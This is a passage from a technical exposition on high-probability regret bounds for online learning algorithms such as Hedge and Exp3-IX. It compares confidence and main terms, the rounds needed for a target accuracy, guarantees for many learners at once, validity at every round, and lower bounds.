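| 27,500 | 135 | 135 |
| 1,000,000 | 194 | 815 |
| 100,000,000 | 277 | 8,150 |

The noise term exceeds the first term from about 27,500 rounds on. The first term also depends on δ, through the bound on the largest gradient. If we count only the part without δ, 4.5·(1 + ln T), the noise term is larger from about 2,300 rounds on.

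This crossing is a property of the bound and probably not of the algorithm. The simulated regret grew only like ln T. With the doubled step size discussed earlier, the noise term stays below 0.2 here at every horizon.

The confidence term can also exceed the main term under full feedback when losses are small, as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out. Suppose the learner knows that the best policy's total loss will be at most L*, which is much smaller than T. A suitable learning rate then gives a main term of √(2L*·ln N) + ln N, but the Azuma–Hoeffding term is still √(T·ln(1/δ)/2). For L* = 1,000, N = 10 policies, T = 1,000,000 rounds and δ = 0.001, the main term is about 70 and the confidence term is about 1,858.

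Their remedy is a variance-based inequality like Freedman's. The variances of all the draws add up to at most the learner's total mean loss L̄. The confidence term becomes

√(2L̄·ln(1/δ)) + (2√2/3)·ln(1/δ)

Here L̄ is at most 1,070, which makes the term 128. That is still 1.8 times the main term instead of 26 times, and the threshold is back near 1/N.

If both terms fall like 1/T, apart from an extra ln T factor in the main term, the main term eventually becomes larger at any fixed δ, because the threshold below which the confidence term is larger is a power of 1/T. This is the case for the excess loss in Kakade and Tewari's analysis, where the terms are of order ln T/T and ln(1/δ)/T.

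### Rounds needed for a given accuracy

A user often starts from the other end, with a target ε for the averaged regret, and asks how long the learner has to run. Solving the bounds for T gives

- for Hedge, T = ( √(ln N) + √(ln(1/δ)) )²/(2ε²);
- for Exp3-IX tuned for δ, T = 8K·ln(K/δ)/ε²;
- for Exp3-IX tuned without δ, T = 2K·( 2·ln K + ln(2/δ) )²/(ε²·ln K).

For small δ, the required T grows like ln(1/δ) in the first two cases and like ln²(1/δ) in the third. With 10 actions or policies and ε = 0.01, the formulas give the following numbers of rounds.

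| δ | Hedge | Exp3-IX, tuned for δ | Exp3-IX, tuned without δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 53,000 | 4.2 million | 6.0 million |
| 0.001 | 86,000 | 7.4 million | 12.9 million |
| 10^(−6) | 137,000 | 12.9 million | 31.7 million |
| 10^(−12) | 229,000 | 23.9 million | 94.2 million |

Reducing δ from 10^(−6) to 10^(−12) doubles ln(1/δ). The tuned learner then needs 1.9 times as many rounds and the untuned one 3.0 times as many. As δ shrinks further, the factors for each doubling of ln(1/δ) approach 2 and 4.

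Increasing confidence takes fewer extra rounds than improving accuracy. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies the rounds the untuned learner needs by 2.2, while halving ε multiplies the rounds every learner in the table needs by 4. Guaranteeing high confidence from an expected-regret bound alone takes many more rounds. If the regret cannot be negative, Markov's inequality turns an expected regret of √(2KT·ln K) into a requirement of 2K·ln K/(ε²δ²) rounds, which is 460 billion at δ = 0.001.

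### Many learners at once

Suppose a company runs a separate learner in each of 1,000 shops and gives each a 99.9% guarantee. If the failures are independent and as frequent as the guarantee allows, at least one shop fails with probability 63%. If each of M learners instead has a failure probability of at most δ/M, a union bound shows that all the guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the failures are related. The union bound is nearly tight when the failures are independent.

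The change adds ln M to ln(1/δ). How much that costs depends on whether the logarithm is under the root. For M = 1,000, K = N = 10, T = 10^6 and δ = 0.05:

- Hedge's confidence term rises from 1,224 to 2,225.
- The bound for Exp3-IX tuned for δ/M rises from 20,590 to 31,250.
- The published bound for untuned Exp3-IX rises from 24,450 to 44,810.

The number of learners also affects which term is larger. At K = 10 and δ = 0.05, a single learner is above the published threshold of 0.02, so the main term is larger. With three learners, each gets a δ of 0.017, which is below the threshold, so the confidence term is larger. With the constant from the proof, the confidence term becomes larger only with more than 250 learners.

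The confidence term is much smaller for a bound on the sum of the learners' regrets than for a bound on every learner's regret. The M·T draws of M Hedge learners form one martingale difference sequence, provided that no opponent sees a draw before it sets that round's losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the randomness of the draws therefore adds at most √(MT·ln(1/δ)/2) to the total regret. In the example this is 38,700, or 39 per learner, compared with a main term of 1,073 per learner. The value of δ below which the confidence term exceeds the main term falls from 1/N to N^(−M), so the confidence term hardly matters for the sum of many learners' regrets.

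### Validity at every round

A regret bound for round T applies only at that round, which must be chosen beforehand. Someone who watches the learner and may stop it at any moment needs a bound that holds at all rounds simultaneously. Not needing to know T is a separate property. Neu's version for an unknown horizon has it, but its theorem covers only one round at a time. Mayo uses "anytime" only for guarantees with both properties.

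A bound can hold simultaneously at every round up to a known horizon without becoming larger. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality also limits the largest partial sum, as noted earlier. Similarly, if γ is constant, the probability that the supermartingale in the proof for Exp3-IX ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ.

Some proofs use a looser bound than they need to cover all rounds at once. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022), which studies learners with limited resources, applies the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to each round τ up to T and takes a union bound, replacing δ by δ/T. Because the deviation bound is the same for every τ, the maximal form of the inequality would cover all rounds without the extra ln T. At δ = 0.05 and a million rounds, the union bound makes the confidence term 2.4 times as large.

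The free version gives the same limit at every round, so it is useless early on. For Hedge at δ = 0.05 the limit is 1,224, but regret after 1,000 rounds cannot exceed 1,000. A limit that grows like √t from the start needs a different argument. *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences* (2021) describes the common method, which applies a maximal inequality separately on epochs of geometrically increasing length. For Hedge it can work as follows.

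1. Let epoch k run from round 2^k to round 2^(k+1) − 1, starting with k = 0.
2. Give it a failure probability of δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)). These add up to δ over all epochs.
3. Apply the maximal inequality with horizon 2^(k+1). Throughout the epoch, the luck of the draws adds at most √( 2^k·ln((k + 1)(k + 2)/δ) ).

Since k is about log₂ t, the extra logarithm is of order ln ln t. After 1,000 rounds, the limit is 63. The table compares the options at round 10^6 for δ = 0.05.

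| The limit holds at | Method | Limit at round 10^6 |
|---|---|---|
| round 10^6 only | Azuma–Hoeffding | 1,224 |
| every round up to 10^6 | maximal form, constant limit | 1,224 |
| every round up to 10^6 | union bound, δ/T per round | 2,899 |
| every round, without end | doubling epochs | 2,177 |
| every round, without end | union bound, δ/(t(t + 1)) for round t | 3,913 |

No method can remove the ln ln t. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a sum of t independent terms with standard deviation σ keeps returning to about σ√(2t·ln ln t). *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) concludes that an interval for a mean that is valid at every round cannot shrink faster than order √(ln ln t/t). It also explains that the asymptotically best interval may be a poor choice in practice, because the total failure probability is shared across all rounds, so an interval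 that is tighter late in the run has to be looser early on.

*Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses a simpler interval. After n plays of a pair of actions, its estimate of that pair's payoff is within

√( (4·ln(1/δ) + 2·ln(1 + n))/n )

of the truth, at all times together. The cost of covering all times is now ln n instead of ln ln n. It exceeds the cost of confidence once n passes 1/δ², which is only 400 plays at δ = 0.05.

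For Exp3-IX with an unknown horizon, one application of the lemma cannot cover all horizons, because the proof uses a weight that depends on the final round. Epochs of doubling length can cover them all, but epoch k adds ln((k + 1)(k + 2)), about 6 at a million rounds, to ln(1/δ). This extra logarithm is not under a square root. With the constant from the proof and K = 10, it adds about 12,900 to a bound whose main term is 19,200. The same step added about 950 for Hedge.

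In Mayo's bound for the unit ball, the extra term for validity at every round is again under the square root. The algorithm divides δ among intervals in which its scale parameter doubles, with shares proportional to 1/(j + 1)². The square root then contains ln(e/δ) + ln ln(e²T), which is 4.0 + 2.8 at δ = 0.05 and a million rounds, so validity at every round makes the bound 30% larger. At this δ, the second term exceeds the first only after more than 10^22 rounds.

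### What the comparison says about actual regret

All these thresholds compare two terms of an upper bound, so they can change even when the learner doesn't. At K = 10 and δ = 0.001, the published confidence term of Exp3-IX is 1.65 times the main term, while the one from the proof is 0.83 times the main term. The algorithm, its parameters and its regret are the same in both cases. Likewise, Exp3.P's threshold is only 0.000007 because its main term has a large constant, 5.15, so the low threshold does not mean that Exp3.P has a thinner tail than Exp3-IX.

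A lower bound can show whether both terms are unavoidable, and under full feedback they are. The constant in Hedge's main term is the best possible for large T and N, and *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) proves a lower bound of the same order for finite T and N. The proof relies on how large the maximum of several independent random walks is likely to be.

Coin flips also show that both terms can contribute to the regret in the same run. Suppose each of 1,000 policies has a loss of 0 or 1, set by an independent fair coin flip, in each of a million rounds. Any learner's total loss then exceeds 500,000 by at least 1,439 with probability 0.002, and the best policy's total is at least 1,231 below 500,000 with probability 0.999. Both events therefore happen together, giving a regret of at least 2,670, with probability at least 0.001. Hedge's upper bound at δ =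 0.001 is 1,858 + 1,858 = 3,717, so the bound is at most 40% too high here, where its two terms are equal.

The evidence for bandits is much looser. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) studies the smallest regret bound that any algorithm can guarantee with probability 1 − δ on every problem in a class. For K arms with normal rewards, it proves that this bound is at least of order √(KT·ln(1/δ)). One of its tools compares two problems. If the regrets in the two always add up to at least 2Δ, and the relative entropy between them is below ln(1/(4δ(1 − δ))), then no algorithm can guarantee a regret below Δ with probability 1 − δ on both.

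For two arms with noise of standard deviation 1, we can take one problem in which the second arm is better by a small gap and another in which it is worse by the same gap. The condition then gives

√( T·ln(1/(4δ(1 − δ)))/8 )

Over a million rounds, this is 190 at δ = 0.25 and 831 at δ = 0.001. Regret here is the sum of gaps, so the increase comes entirely from how hard it is to tell the arms apart.

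The linear term has weaker numerical support. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore's linear lower bound applies to a learner whose expected regret is at most C·√((K − 1)T). It exceeds that limit only when ln(1/(4δ)) is above 203·C², which for C = 1 requires a δ below about 10^(−89). In the upper bound for Exp3-IX with ten actions, the confidence term overtakes the main term at a δ of 0.02 or 0.0002, but the lower bound does not rule out an actual crossing at a δ many orders of magnitude smaller.

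In the earlier comparison for ten actions, the upper bound was about 80 times the lower bound. The required T grows with the square of the constant, so the corresponding numbers of rounds differ by a factor of more than 6,000. The 7.4 million rounds in the table are enough for an averaged regret of 0.01 at δ = 0.001, but a learner may need far fewer.
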